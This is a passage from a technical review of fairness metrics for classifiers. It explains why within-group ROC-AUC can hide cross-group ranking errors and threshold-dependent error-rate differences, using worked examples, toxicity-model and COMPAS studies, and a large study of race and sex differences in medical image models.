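Differences in equipment can make ROC areas unequal too. In *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms*, a classifier for diabetic eye disease did worse on lower-quality images by every measure, so if one group's clinics have older cameras, the classifier may have a lower ROC-AUC for that group. Test sets that combine hospitals can also make a difference between hospitals look like a difference between groups, as *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026) points out.

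Doctors' choices about whom to scan change the mix of images. If doctors scanned only a fifth of group A's patients with a risk of 0.1, but everyone with a risk of 0.9, A's ROC-AUC would fall from 0.90 to 0.81. It would fall because the test set would contain fewer of the patients who are easy to rule out, even though the classifier and the disease would be the same.

Selective testing can also produce wrong labels. *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (2022) studies this problem using differences in ROC-AUC. Suppose a classifier has a true ROC-AUC of 0.90 in two groups, but 10% of the recorded negatives in one group are untested patients who are sick. If their scores resemble those of the other sick patients, a recorded positive outranks them half the time. The measured ROC-AUC for that group is then 0.9 × 0.90 + 0.1 × 0.50 = 0.86, and the gap of 0.04 between the groups comes entirely from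 missed diagnoses.

These effects can be small in some datasets. In the chest X-ray tests by Glocker and colleagues, resampling for age and prevalence changed each group's ROC-AUC for effusion and "no finding" by at most about 0.02. On CheXpert, the racial gap for effusion was 0.02 before resampling and 0.03 afterwards. Age and prevalence therefore do not explain that gap, although severity, equipment or labelling still might.

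### A matched comparison of surgical patients

Ladhania, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Paradoxical inflation of prediction model performance measures in minority patient subgroups*, matched patients to investigate an ROC gap in a model that predicts persistent opioid use after surgery from health records and questionnaires, not images. The model's ROC-AUC was 0.93 for Black patients and 0.86 for White patients, although Black patients made up less than 5% of the data.

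The researchers matched each Black patient in the test data with one or two White patients on characteristics such as age, pain and other illnesses. The ROC-AUC for the matched White patients was 0.88 with one match per Black patient and 0.89 with two, and the remaining gap was no longer statistically significant. Ladhania and colleagues conclude that patient characteristics explain much of the original gap. Black patients in the study had more varied health and predicted risk, which made high-risk and low-risk patients easier to separate.

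The reduction is smaller than this conclusion suggests. The gap fell from about 0.07 to 0.05 or 0.04, so more than half of it remained. Matching also discards most of the White patients, which makes any remaining difference harder to detect. The study is still good evidence that a higher ROC-AUC is not necessarily an advantage. Ladhania and colleagues would rather belong to a group with uniformly low risk and a low ROC-AUC than to one with varied risk and a high ROC-AUC. They recommend reporting a matched analysis with any comparison of ROC-AUC between groups.

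### Does an unavoidable gap matter?

An unavoidable gap can still harm people, even when a classifier treats identical images identically. At a shared threshold of 0.5, the classifier in the three-risk example misses the disease in 44% of group B's positives and 10% of group A's. Finding the rest of B's positives would require lowering B's threshold to 0.1, which would label every image in B positive and add 720 false alarms.

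The best possible ROC-AUC also depends on the kind of image. Suppose a better scan divides B's 800 images with a risk of 0.1 into 700 with a risk of 0.02 and 100 with a risk of 0.66. The average risk is unchanged, but the best possible ROC-AUC for B rises from 0.72 to 0.89, almost as high as A's. Collecting more images from the old scanner could not have raised this limit. Jones and colleagues say that better data may be the only known general remedy for differences in presentation that result from unfair care.

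Better labels may also help. Glocker and colleagues cite research that trained a network on knee X-rays to predict the pain patients reported, as a way to reduce unexplained racial disparities in pain. A classifier trained on doctors' usual readings would repeat the doctors' oversights.

Pfohl and colleagues limit their argument to cases where the data represent the intended population, the labels are unbiased, and predicting accurately for each group serves the fairness goal. Outside those conditions, a weighted test can make an injustice look like a harmless difference between patients. For example, if group B has a lower ROC-AUC because its hospitals use poor scanners, matching the groups on image quality may remove the difference. It would be correct to conclude that the scanners caused the difference, but the hospitals would still need to replace them.

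## Comment-moderation and recidivism scores: ranking errors between groups

A ROC-AUC computed within a group compares only members of that group. Two groups can therefore have equal AUCs even if the classifier tends to rank healthy people in one group above sick people in the other. In 2019, researchers studying abusive online comments and predictions of reoffending defined measures that compare rankings between groups. A few image studies have since adopted them.

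### Raising one group's scores by a level

If every group B score in the worked example's three-level classifier rises by one level, B's former top scores form a new level above all of A's scores.

| Score | A: positives | A: negatives | B: positives | B: negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest | 0 | 0 | 60% | 10% |
| Top | 60% | 10% | 30% | 30% |
| Middle | 30% | 30% | 10% | 60% |
| Bottom | 10% | 60% | 0 | 0 |

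The order within B has not changed, so both groups still have a ROC-AUC of 0.825 and the ROC gap is still 0. The PR areas have not changed either.

Counting each tie as half, A's positives outrank B's negatives with probability 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 0.30 = 0.54, barely better than chance. The 0.75 is for a positive with the top score, which outranks the 60% of B's negatives in the middle level and ties with the 30% in the top level. The 0.30 is for a positive with the middle score, which only ties with the 60%. A positive with the bottom score outranks none. B's positives outrank A's negatives with probability 0.96.

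With a shared threshold at the top score, the classifier misses 40% of the sick patients in A (TPR 0.6) and 10% of those in B (TPR 0.9), and it wrongly flags 10% of the healthy patients in A (FPR 0.1) and 40% of those in B (FPR 0.4). Group A is worse off if a positive result leads to treatment, because more of its sick patients go without it, while group B is worse off if a positive result leads to an accusation, because more of its members are wrongly flagged.

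### Measures for comment moderation

Borkan and colleagues wanted to detect such shifts in models that score comments for toxicity, meaning rudeness or disrespect that might drive people out of a conversation. Each group consists of comments that mention a particular identity, such as gay or Muslim, and the rest of the data is called the background. They define three areas under the ROC curve, which differ only in whether the positives and negatives come from the group or the background. The last column gives their values for group B in the shift example, with A as the background.

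| Measure | Positives from | Negatives from | Value for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subgroup AUC | Group | Group | 0.825 |
| BPSN AUC (background positive, subgroup negative) | Background | Group | 0.54 |
| BNSP AUC (background negative, subgroup positive) | Group | Background | 0.96 |

A low BPSN AUC means the group's negatives score too high and are likely to become false positives at a shared threshold. A low BNSP AUC means its positives score too low and are likely to be missed.

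Two further measures compare the scores of examples with the same label. The positive average equality gap is the chance that a random positive from the group outscores a random positive from the background, minus one half. The negative average equality gap does the same for negatives. Both range from −0.5 to 0.5, and both are 0.335 for group B. One of the paper's definitions has the opposite sign, but its tables use the sign given here. The equality gaps can detect a shift in scores too small to put negatives above positives. In a simulated example, all three areas were 0.99 or higher, while both equality gaps were 0.42.

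None of the five measures detected a difference when a group's scores had the same averages but were more widely spread, without overlapping. An equality gap of 0 guarantees equal TPRs (or equal FPRs, for the negative version) at only one threshold.

Borkan and colleagues tested two versions of a public toxicity model from Jigsaw, a Google unit. The test set had 77,000 simple sentences built from templates and 50 identity words, and half of the sentences were toxic. Each cell gives the old version's value, then the new version's.

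| Word | Subgroup AUC | BPSN AUC | BNSP AUC | Negative equality gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| homosexual | 0.98, 1.00 | 0.43, 0.91 | 1.00, 1.00 | 0.50, 0.45 |
| gay | 0.98, 1.00 | 0.57, 0.84 | 1.00, 1.00 | 0.48, 0.47 |
| lesbian | 0.99, 1.00 | 0.67, 0.98 | 1.00, 1.00 | 0.47, 0.41 |
| straight | 1.00, 1.00 | 1.00, 1.00 | 0.94, 0.98 | −0.26, −0.17 |

The old version scored a harmless sentence containing "homosexual" above a toxic background sentence more than half the time, even though its subgroup AUCs showed almost no problems. The developers trained the new version on additional harmless comments containing such words, which removed most of these ranking errors. The shift in scores remained, however, and a harmless sentence with "homosexual" still outscored about 95% of other harmless sentences.

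Borkan and colleagues also collected 1.8 million real comments, and people annotated 450,000 of them for the identities mentioned. The models did worse on the real comments than on the templates, and their results varied more between groups. The new version improved mainly on comments under 100 characters, which the additional training data had targeted.

### Why pinned AUC failed

The same team had earlier used a single number, pinned AUC. To compute it for a group, researchers mix equal numbers of examples from the group and the whole dataset, then take the ROC-AUC of the mixture. A score shift usually lowers pinned AUC because the mixture includes pairs from different groups.

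In *Limitations of Pinned AUC for Measuring Unintended Bias* (2019), Borkan, Dixon and colleagues explain why they abandoned pinned AUC. The metric is a weighted average of four AUCs, two for pairs from the same source and two for pairs across sources. Each AUC is weighted by its share of all positive-negative pairs, which depends on the base rates.

In the shift example, suppose half of the mixture comes from B and, for simplicity, the other half comes from A alone, which has a base rate of 50%. Pinned AUC for B is then 0.68 if B's base rate is 10%, 0.79 if it is 50%, and 0.88 if it is 90%. Without the shift it would be 0.825 in every case, so at a base rate of 90% the shift appears to have improved the classifier. This happens because the shift does the most damage to pairs of a positive from A and a negative from B, which are rare when B has few negatives.

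In a test on the template sentences, the team randomly removed half of the harmless sentences containing "gay", leaving 1,136 of the 1,514 sentences with that word. Over 100 such removals, the old model's pinned AUC for the word rose from 0.87 to an average of 0.91, although the model had not changed. Real comments have similar imbalances. About 28% of those annotated as mentioning homosexuality were toxic, compared with 8% of all comments. The BPSN and BNSP AUCs avoid the problem because each takes all its positives from one source and all its negatives from another.

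### The COMPAS dispute

COMPAS scores US defendants on their risk of reoffending. In 2016, ProPublica reported that it was biased against Black defendants, citing differences in TPR and FPR between Black and white defendants. The company behind COMPAS, Northpointe (now Equivant), replied that the scores were fair, partly because their ROC-AUC was about the same for both groups, which it called "accuracy equity".

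Kallus and Zhou (2019), in *The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification*, argue that this defence leaves out ranking errors between groups. They define the cross-group area, or xAUC, as

xAUC(a, b) = Pr(s⁺ from group a > s⁻ from group b),

and take the difference between xAUC(a, b) and xAUC(b, a) as the disparity. With only two groups, these are the same quantities as the BNSP and BPSN AUCs.

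Kallus and Zhou trained a logistic regression on the records of 6,167 people in the COMPAS data instead of using the company's coarser scores. They gave the positive label to people who did not reoffend, so a higher score means lower predicted risk.

| Positives (did not reoffend) | Negatives (reoffended) | Area |
|---|---|---|
| Black | Black | 0.737 |
| White | White | 0.701 |
| Black | White | 0.604 |
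| White | Black | 0.813 |

The ROC gap is 0.036 in favour of Black defendants. But the model ranked a Black defendant who did not reoffend as a greater risk than a white defendant who did about 40% of the time. The reverse error occurred about 19% of the time. A second model, trained to optimize the ranking directly, gave nearly the same results.

A disparity can occur even when the ROC gap is 0. In heart disease data from the Framingham study, Kallus and Zhou found a ROC-AUC of 0.768 for both men and women. Men who developed the disease outscored women who did not with probability 0.795, while women who developed it outscored men who did not with probability 0.737.

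### Base rates and the cross-group area

Like ROC-AUC, each cross-group area stays the same on average if someone randomly discards positives or negatives. But a gap between the two areas can arise because the scores correctly reflect the groups' different base rates.

In the original three-level example, without the shift, both cross-group areas are 0.825, but those scores cannot be calibrated for both groups. A developer could calibrate them by replacing each score with the observed frequency of positives for that level and group, which gives 0.86, 0.50 and 0.14 in A, and 0.40, 0.10 and 0.02 in B. A's positives would then outrank B's negatives with probability 0.99, but B's positives would outrank A's negatives with probability only 0.36. The ROC gap would still be 0.

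Kallus and Zhou report that their COMPAS model was well calibrated for each racial group, so part of its disparity may have this cause. They acknowledge that, when base rates differ, treating the disparity as wrong assumes that people with the same outcome should face similar ranking risks regardless of group. This principle is reasonable but conflicts with ranking people by their actual risk. Rescaling one group's scores to bring the two areas close together, at 0.724 and 0.716, lowered the overall ROC-AUC slightly, from 0.743 to 0.730. They present the rescaling as an illustration and doubt that adjusting risk scores is always appropriate.

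### Combining areas within and between groups

Equalizing the two cross-group areas is not sufficient either. *Minimax AUC Fairness* (Yang, Ko and colleagues, 2022) gives a hiring example in which a qualified woman outranks an unqualified woman with probability 0.80 but an unqualified man with probability 0.60. If the same is true with the sexes reversed, the ROC gap and the xAUC disparity are both 0, although qualified applicants are less likely to outrank unqualified applicants of the other sex than those of their own.

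Yang and colleagues would ideally make all four areas equal, but in practice they train a model to raise the lowest one, which avoids rewarding it for lowering the others. This approach extends worst-group AUC. In the shift example, worst-group AUC stays at 0.825, while the lowest of the four areas falls to 0.54.

There are k² areas for k groups. *An Empirical Characterization of Fair Machine Learning For Clinical Risk Prediction* (2020) reduces this to two per group by comparing the group's positives with the negatives of all other groups, and its negatives with the other groups' positives.

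In *A Simplified Metric to Streamline Between-Group Fairness Assessment for Predictive Models*, Wang, Hong and colleagues (2026) report one number per group, the group-level AUC (gAUC). It covers every positive-negative pair in which at least one person belongs to the group. They applied it to PREVENT, an equation that predicts heart disease and stroke, in 166,088 patients. The ordinary ROC-AUC was 0.772 for Black, 0.773 for white and 0.785 for Asian patients, but the gAUC was 0.790, 0.789 and 0.710 respectively.

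The result shows that near-equal areas within groups can hide differences between them, but gAUC is difficult to interpret. It averages the two cross-group areas, so it does not show the direction of a shift. If A and B had equal sizes and base rates in the shift example, both would have a gAUC of 0.775. With base rates of 50% and 10% and the original numbers of images, A has 0.60 and B has 0.70. gAUC therefore depends on the mix of pairs, which also made pinned AUC unreliable. A version of the measure that uses the time until patients fell ill put Asian patients highest, at 0.840, instead of lowest. Reporting two numbers per group would avoid these problems and seems to take little extra effort.

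### Curves that cross

Two groups' curves can also differ when the areas under them are equal. Suppose 60% of positives in group D get a high score, while the other positives and all negatives get a low one. In group E, all positives and 40% of negatives get a high score, and the other negatives get a low one. Both groups have a ROC-AUC of 0.80.

If a clinic can accept no false positives, the classifier finds 60% of the sick patients in D and none in E. If it can accept an FPR of 0.4, the classifier finds every sick patient in E but only 76% of those in D, because after the first 60% it does no better than chance. The curves cross at an FPR of about 0.29, and the areas under them are equal because D's advantage below that point is as large as E's advantage above it.

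Two groups can have equal cross-group areas and still have different error rates at a given threshold. *Learning Fair Scoring Functions* (Vogel, Bellet and Clémençon, 2020) gives a lending example in which people who would not repay have the same distribution of scores in both groups, and people who would repay are equally likely to outrank them in either group, so all four areas are equal. Yet at a strict threshold the bank rejects 30% of creditworthy applicants in one group and 60% in the other. These rejection rates are equal at only one useful threshold, where about a quarter of those who would not repay get a loan.

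Gardner, Brooks and Baker proposed ABROCA (absolute between-ROC area) in 2019 for models that predict how students will do. It is the area between the two groups' ROC curves, counted as positive whichever curve is higher:

ABROCA = ∫ |TPR_a(x) − TPR_b(x)| dx,

where x is the FPR and runs from 0 to 1. For groups D and E it is 0.17. It equals the ROC gap if the curves do not cross and exceeds it if they do. In the shift example it is 0, because both groups still have the same curve.

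Chance also makes ROC curves cross. In *ABROCA Distributions For Algorithmic Bias Assessment*, Borchers and Baker (2025) simulated pairs of groups with identical true curves and a ROC-AUC of 0.8, repeating each setting 1,000 times. The median ABROCA was 0.08 with 100 test cases, 0.04 with 500 and 0.03 with 1,000. The distribution was skewed towards high values, especially when one group or one outcome was rare. With 100 test cases, even the lower end of the 95% interval was 0.03, so a researcher could easily mistake noise for bias.

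ABROCA is most useful when two groups' ROC curves have different shapes but similar areas under them, which is also when chance inflates it most. This is a particular concern for the small minority groups in medical test sets. Borchers and Baker have published code that simulates how large a value to expect by chance in a given study.

### Requiring whole curves to match

A stricter requirement is that the groups have similar error rates at every threshold. Vummintala, Das and Gujar (2024), in *FROC*, call a classifier fair if

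|TPR_a − TPR_b| + |FPR_a − FPR_b| ≤ ε

at every shared threshold, for some small ε. This extends equalized odds from one threshold to all of them. In the shift example the sum reaches 0.7, so the classifier would fail. The paper's formal definition, however, compares TPRs at the same FPR, and under that version the shifted classifier would pass with a difference of 0. Anyone using the measure needs to say which version they mean.

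Vummintala and colleagues also offer a way to meet the requirement without retraining. The method cannot raise the lower curve, so it lowers the higher one by ignoring some people's scores and classifying those people as positive or negative at random. On the Adult income data, reducing the largest difference between the curves for men and women from 0.08 to 0.05 lowered accuracy by less than 0.1%. The loss was small because the curves were already close, but the method is still deliberate levelling down. In a clinic, it would mean discarding useful information about some patients.

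The method assumes that one curve lies above the other. Vummintala and colleagues say that the curves they examined crossed only where FPR is at most 0.2 or TPR is at least 0.5, and that practitioners typically avoid those regions. The claim about practitioners is wrong for medical imaging. The RARE25 endoscopy challenge, for example, set its threshold to find 90% of early cancers, which is a TPR of 0.9.

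Vogel and colleagues consider matching entire score distributions too restrictive because it can ruin the ranking. They instead require the distributions to match at a few points in the range where the threshold is likely to be. On the COMPAS and Adult data, constraints at two points were enough to align the groups' distributions throughout the top quarter of the range. When they equalized only the cross-group areas on Adult, a small bias against men appeared among the top scores.

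Other researchers average unfairness over thresholds. *Retiring ΔDP* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) does this for demographic parity. Its measure, ABCC, is the area between the two groups' cumulative score distributions, which equals the average difference in the share called positive over all thresholds from 0 to 1. In one of the paper's examples, four people in one group score 0.4 and a fifth scores 0.9, while everyone in the other group scores 0.5. Both groups average 0.5, but ABCC is 0.16. *Exploring AUC-like metrics to propose threshold-independent fairness evaluation* makes a similar case for credit scoring, where lenders change their thresholds with the economy.

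ABCC ignores the true labels, so a classifier that correctly gives higher scores to a group with more disease has a positive ABCC. The average equality gaps avoid this by comparing only examples with the same true label. But these gaps are signed, so opposite differences at high and low thresholds can cancel, which cannot happen with ABCC.

### Use in image studies

Few image studies have used these measures. The medical benchmarks described earlier compare areas within groups. *Preserving AUC Fairness in Learning with Noisy Protected Groups* (Wu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) includes cross-group areas for a deepfake detector. It measures unfairness as the largest difference between the overall ROC-AUC and any within-group or cross-group area. Group labels are a particular problem for such images because a generated face has no true gender or race, and its labels often come from other models.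 When Wu and colleagues randomly changed the group labels of up to half the training images, unfairness on the test images increased. Vummintala and colleagues tested their method on the face images in CelebA as well as on tabular data.

Medical image studies more often report each group's area under the curve together with error rates at one threshold. *MultiFair* (2025), which trains on data including chest X-rays, raised the ROC-AUCs of several groups but did not always achieve the smallest equalized-odds gaps. It notes that better ranking within groups does not guarantee smaller gaps at a fixed threshold. *Worst-Group Equalized Odds Regularization for Multi-Attribute Fair Medical Image Classification* (2026) targets the range of scores in which groups' error rates differ most. On one dataset, it cut the equalized-odds gap from 0.254 to 0.127, while the overall ROC-AUC fell by only 0.007.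 Both results fit the shift example, and the next section describes such shifts in real image models.

### A shared worklist of scans

Cross-group ranking matters whenever patients from different groups wait in the same queue. Suppose a radiologist reads the 600 scans from the worked example in order of score, with ties in random order. Group A has 50 sick and 50 healthy patients, and group B has 50 sick and 450 healthy patients. The table gives the average number of scans the radiologist reads before reaching a sick patient.

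| Scores | Overall ROC-AUC | Scans ahead of a sick patient in A | Scans ahead of a sick patient in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.825 | 137 | 137 |
| B raised by one level | 0.70 | 282 | 114 |
| Calibrated within each group | 0.88 | 41 | 182 |

The ROC gap and ABROCA are both 0 in all three rows. The shift doubles the wait for sick patients in A and shortens it only slightly for those in B. The shift has no medical justification, and the hospital should correct it.

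Calibrated scores give sick patients the shortest average wait, 111 scans instead of 137. But sick patients in B wait more than four times as long as those in A, because the disease is rarer in B. Some hospitals might accept this difference to find more cases early, while others might prefer the original scores, which treat sick patients in both groups alike. A cross-group area can show the difference in waiting times, but it doesn't determine which ranking is fairer.

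If the radiologist has time for only the first 60 scans, the order of the rest does not matter. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *FairPOT*, therefore compute the two cross-group areas among only the highest-scoring patients. For a disease with a prevalence of 3%, they suggest that doctors might look at the top 10%. This measure leaves out sick patients who score below the cutoff, so it needs to be reported with the share of each group's sick patients who score above it.

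Separate thresholds or queues for each group largely avoid the problem of ranking errors between groups, as does a screening programme for one age band. But a hospital may not know every patient's group, and Kallus and Zhou point out that laws against treating groups differently can require a shared threshold.

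## Race and sex differences in 133 medical image models

Chest X-ray models can give racial groups clearly different false positive rates (FPRs) at a shared threshold without any detectable difference in ROC-AUC. In *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026), Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues found this in most of the chest X-ray models they tested. The study covers 133 models and 702,206 images from ten public datasets. A shift in one group's scores relative to another's would produce the same pattern. The study is weaker evidence for equal ranking accuracy across groups than for the FPR differences, because its test could miss ROC gaps large enough to matter.

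### Models and data

In each model, an encoder (a pretrained network) turns an image into a list of several hundred numbers, and a logistic regression converts the list into a score for one finding. Lotfinia and colleagues left the encoders unchanged and fitted only the logistic regressions. Nine encoders and 13 chest X-ray findings, such as pneumothorax (a collapsed lung), give 117 models. Eight more models detect malignant skin lesions, and another eight detect glaucoma in retinal images.

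Each model uses one threshold for all groups and hospitals, set so that 80% of the positive validation images score at or above it. For each model, the researchers calculated the gaps in ROC-AUC, sensitivity and FPR by subtracting the lowest group value from the highest.

Of the six chest X-ray datasets, only MIMIC (11,179 test patients) and CheXpert (9,810) record race. The racial groups are White, Black, Asian, and Hispanic or Latino. All 552 Hispanic or Latino test patients are in MIMIC, so CheXpert has only three groups to compare.

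### Gaps that chance alone produces

An unsigned gap averages above 0 even when a model does equally well in every group, and this average grows with the number of groups. If there is no true difference and each group's ROC-AUC has a standard error of 0.02, the expected gap is 0.023 with two groups, 0.034 with three and 0.041 with four.

To find the gap expected by chance for each model, Lotfinia and colleagues resampled the test set 1,000 times. Each time, they drew patients at random, with replacement, until they had as many as in the original set, and included all images from each patient drawn. The table shows one resample for a made-up model.

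| ROC-AUC | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Highest minus lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full test set | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.06 |
| One resample | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.09 |
| Resample minus full test set | +0.02 | −0.01 | −0.01 | 0.03 |

Subtracting each group's own value removes any true difference between the groups and leaves the random variation. The 0.03 in the last row is called a recentred gap, and the average of 1,000 recentred gaps is the gap expected by chance. The p value is the number of recentred gaps at least as large as the observed gap, plus 1, divided by 1,001. If 120 recentred gaps are at least as large as the observed gap of 0.06, p is 121/1,001, or 0.12, and the observed gap is not significant.

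Testing hundreds of models would produce some low p values by chance, so the researchers applied the Benjamini-Hochberg correction, which is meant to keep false positives to 5% of the significant results. They also report a critical value for each test, which is roughly the gap needed for significance before this correction. It equals the mean of the recentred gaps plus 1.645 times their standard deviation.

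### Race differences within each hospital

The table gives medians over the 117 chest X-ray models, with the difference expected by chance in brackets.

| Test patients | ROC gap | Models with a significant ROC gap | FPR difference | Models with a significant FPR difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC | 0.060 (0.046) | 0 | 0.118 (0.038) | 107 |
| CheXpert | 0.034 (0.033) | 0 | 0.059 (0.029) | 54 |
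| All hospitals together | 0.059 (0.035) | 40 | 0.210 (0.030) | 117 |

In the median MIMIC model, the group with the highest FPR had 12 more false positives per 100 images without the finding than the group with the lowest. The gap in the median CheXpert model was 6. No race difference in sensitivity was significant at either hospital, perhaps because most findings have far fewer positive images than negative ones, which makes sensitivity harder to measure.

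Combining the hospitals' data made the FPR difference nearly twice as large as in MIMIC alone. Across all hospitals, for example, one pneumothorax model wrongly flagged 34% of the images of Asian patients without the condition and 11% of those of Hispanic or Latino patients without it. But 77% of the Asian patients were in CheXpert, while all the Hispanic or Latino patients were in MIMIC. A model with an FPR of 40% for everyone in CheXpert and 15% for everyone in MIMIC would show no racial difference at either hospital. If every patient had the same number of images, its combined FPR would still be 34% for Asian patients and 15% for Hispanic or Latino patients.

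Lotfinia and colleagues give the same explanation for the 40 significant ROC gaps in the combined data, and recommend reporting each hospital separately. The advice is sound, because a combined ROC-AUC also compares positives from one hospital with negatives from another. However, the median ROC gap was almost the same in the combined data (0.059) as in MIMIC alone (0.060). The gap expected by chance was 0.035 in the combined data and 0.046 in MIMIC alone, which has fewer patients. Some of the 40 gaps may therefore have lost significance in MIMIC only because the sample was smaller.

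### Real gaps the test could miss

In MIMIC, the median critical value for the ROC gap was 0.082, so a model could have areas under the ROC curve of 0.88 for one group and 0.81 for another without reaching it. In CheXpert, the critical value was 0.065.

The correction for multiple tests makes significance even harder to reach. With 1,000 resamples, the smallest possible p value is about 0.001. Lotfinia and colleagues corrected the 117 models together with 299 others, described below. With 416 tests, a p value of 0.001 is significant under the Benjamini-Hochberg method only if at least nine tests pass together. An ROC gap in just a few models therefore could not have been significant, however large it was.

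An experiment in the study roughly shows the test's power. The researchers shuffled the race labels among patients, so that the groups differed only by chance, and then added random noise to the smallest group's scores to make its ranking worse. With moderate noise, the median ROC gap was 0.042 and the test detected a gap 25% of the time. With twice as much noise, the median gap was 0.078 and the test detected a gap 64% of the time. These tests combined both hospitals and did not correct for multiple testing, so the power within one hospital would be lower.

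ROC gaps of this size can affect patients. Suppose the scores of positives and negatives follow normal distributions with equal spread. At a sensitivity of 80%, a ROC-AUC of 0.85 implies an FPR of 27%, and a ROC-AUC of 0.80 implies 36%. A ROC gap of 0.05, which the test would usually miss, could account for almost 10 extra false positives per 100 healthy patients. The FPR differences alone do not rule out unequal ranking.

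Lotfinia and colleagues acknowledge that groups may differ even where the difference was not statistically significant. They call for larger studies that set a margin in advance and test whether the difference between the groups' ROC areas falls within it.

### Groups at different points on similar curves

Comparing both false positives and missed cases between groups gives better evidence of a score shift. A shift moves a group along its ROC curve, so fewer false positives come with more missed cases. If a model instead ranked one group's images less well, that group would tend to have more false positives, more missed cases or both.

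In MIMIC, racial groups with higher FPRs tended to have higher sensitivity in 107 of the 117 models. The same group had the lowest FPR and the lowest sensitivity in 60 models, compared with about 29 expected if the two rankings were unrelated. The evidence from CheXpert is weaker: FPR and sensitivity tended to rise together in 72 models, and the same group had the lowest of both in 48, compared with 39 expected.

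The pattern is clearest among MIMIC patients under 40. The median true positive rate was 70% for White patients and 50% for Hispanic or Latino patients, with FPRs of 28% and 13%. Under the same assumption of normal distributions, these rates imply ROC areas of about 0.78 and 0.79, so the two groups are at different points on nearly the same curve.

Glocker and colleagues had seen this in a single network. For the label "no finding" in MIMIC, the ROC-AUC was 0.85 for both White and Black patients. At a shared threshold, the TPR was 75% for White patients and 80% for Black patients, and the FPR was 19% and 25%. A false positive for this label is a sick patient whom the model classifies as healthy. *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* calls this underdiagnosis and warns that such a patient may go untreated. After resampling for age and disease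 rates, the FPRs became 20% and 21%. Much of this shift therefore seems to come from differences in age and disease rates between the two groups.

An earlier example comes from face verification software, which scores how similar two photographs are. A false match occurs when the score for photographs of two different people reaches the threshold. In *Characterizing the Variability in Face Recognition Accuracy Relative to Race* (2019), Krishnapriya, Vangara and colleagues tested four programs on 42,620 police photographs of African American people and 10,611 of white people. All four gave higher scores to pairs of African American faces, whether or not the two photographs showed the same person. At a fixed threshold, African Americans therefore had more false matches and generally fewer missed matches.

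The ROC curves did not show this consistent difference. They were better for white people with two of the programs and better for African Americans with the other two. A ROC curve compares the groups at the same false match rate, but each group reaches that rate at a different threshold. Krishnapriya and colleagues conclude that ROC curves are a poor way to compare groups when everyone faces one threshold. Deployed face recognition systems often use one threshold for everyone, according to *Exploring Causes of Demographic Variations In Face Recognition Accuracy* (2023).

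Lotfinia and colleagues instead use the ROC-AUC to find out whether correcting a difference in error rates requires a better model or only a different threshold.

### X-ray view, sex, age and insurance

Racial groups within a hospital may also differ in age and in how technicians took their X-rays. Front-to-back images often come from patients too ill to stand. Lotfinia and colleagues therefore compared groups within each combination of hospital, view and age band, and averaged the differences. The race difference in FPR was still significant in 88 of the 117 models, so view and age do not fully explain it. No ROC gap was significant, but this comparison had very little power, and the median critical value was 0.143. In the median model, only 258 of the 1,000 resamples had both positives and negatives in every group.

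The results for sex were similar to those for race. The FPR difference between men and women was significant in 93 of 117 models in MIMIC, 55 of 117 in CheXpert, 46 of 54 in the Spanish collection PadChest, 36 of 90 in the Vietnamese collection VinDr-CXR, and none of the 54 in the NIH collection. The ROC gap was significant in only eight models, all in PadChest. Seven of these detect an enlarged heart, and they did better for women by 0.023 to 0.036. These gaps are smaller than the median race gap in MIMIC, but there were many more patients of each sex to compare.

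Age is the exception to the general pattern. Within hospitals, ROC gaps between age bands were significant in 64 of the 117 models, and FPR differences were significant in 116. So for many findings, the models rank images better at some ages than at others, and changing thresholds cannot correct that.

Differences by insurance were mostly differences by age. Patients over 60 account for 81% of the images of people on Medicare, the US insurance programme mainly for older people, but only about 30% of the images of people with Medicaid (for people with low incomes) or private insurance. ROC gaps by insurance were significant in 59 models within hospitals, but in none within age bands. Separating the age bands also reduced the number of models with significant FPR differences by insurance from 116 to 18. Smaller groups explain part of this drop, since the FPR difference expected by chance rose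 from 0.020 to 0.054 while the median observed difference fell only from 0.089 to 0.063.

### Skin and retinal images

None of the ROC gaps for skin or retinal images was significant, whether by skin type, race, ethnicity, sex or age. Differences in sensitivity and FPR by skin type, race and ethnicity were not significant either. The pattern seen in chest X-rays, unequal FPRs despite similar ROC areas, therefore did not appear between racial groups in retinal images or between skin types in skin images.

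Small groups may be the reason. The retinal test set has 244 Asian and 104 Hispanic patients, and only 689 of the skin images show the two darkest of the six skin types. The median critical values for the ROC gap were 0.074 by skin type, 0.077 by race and 0.097 by ethnicity. Age differences were large enough to detect, with a median FPR difference between age bands of 0.319 for skin images and 0.423 for retinal images.

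### Changing the encoder

Lotfinia and colleagues trained 22 encoders of their own on MIMIC images to test whether an encoder's training causes the race differences. They varied the training method, used equal numbers of images from each racial category for some encoders, and removed or added mentions of race, sex and age in the radiology reports for others. They also included an untrained encoder with random weights. With 13 findings for each of the 23 encoders, this gave 299 further models.

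The ROC gap by race was not significant in any of the 299 models at either hospital. The difference in false positive rate (FPR) was significant in 259 models in MIMIC and 140 in CheXpert. The median FPR difference within hospitals hardly depended on the encoder.

| Encoder | Median race difference in FPR |
|---|---|
| Public encoders | 0.092 |
| Trained on all MIMIC training images | 0.089 |
| Trained on racially balanced images | 0.096 |
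| Random weights | 0.093 |

These results make it unlikely that the encoder's training is the main cause. Balancing the training data might still help, because every model's logistic regression learned from the original, unbalanced images. The differences could come from that step, the labels or the patients themselves. Glocker and colleagues found similar evidence when they tested each hospital's model on the other hospital's images. A network trained on CheXpert and one trained on MIMIC had the same FPRs for "no finding" in MIMIC, 19% for White patients and 25% for Black patients.

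Training encoders on pairs of images and reports raised overall ROC-AUC by a median of 0.043 to 0.048 compared with the two other methods. In 76 of 104 comparisons, it also significantly raised the lowest ROC-AUC among the racial groups. The ROC gap did not change significantly in any comparison, so a benchmark that ranks methods by ROC gap would have shown no improvement.

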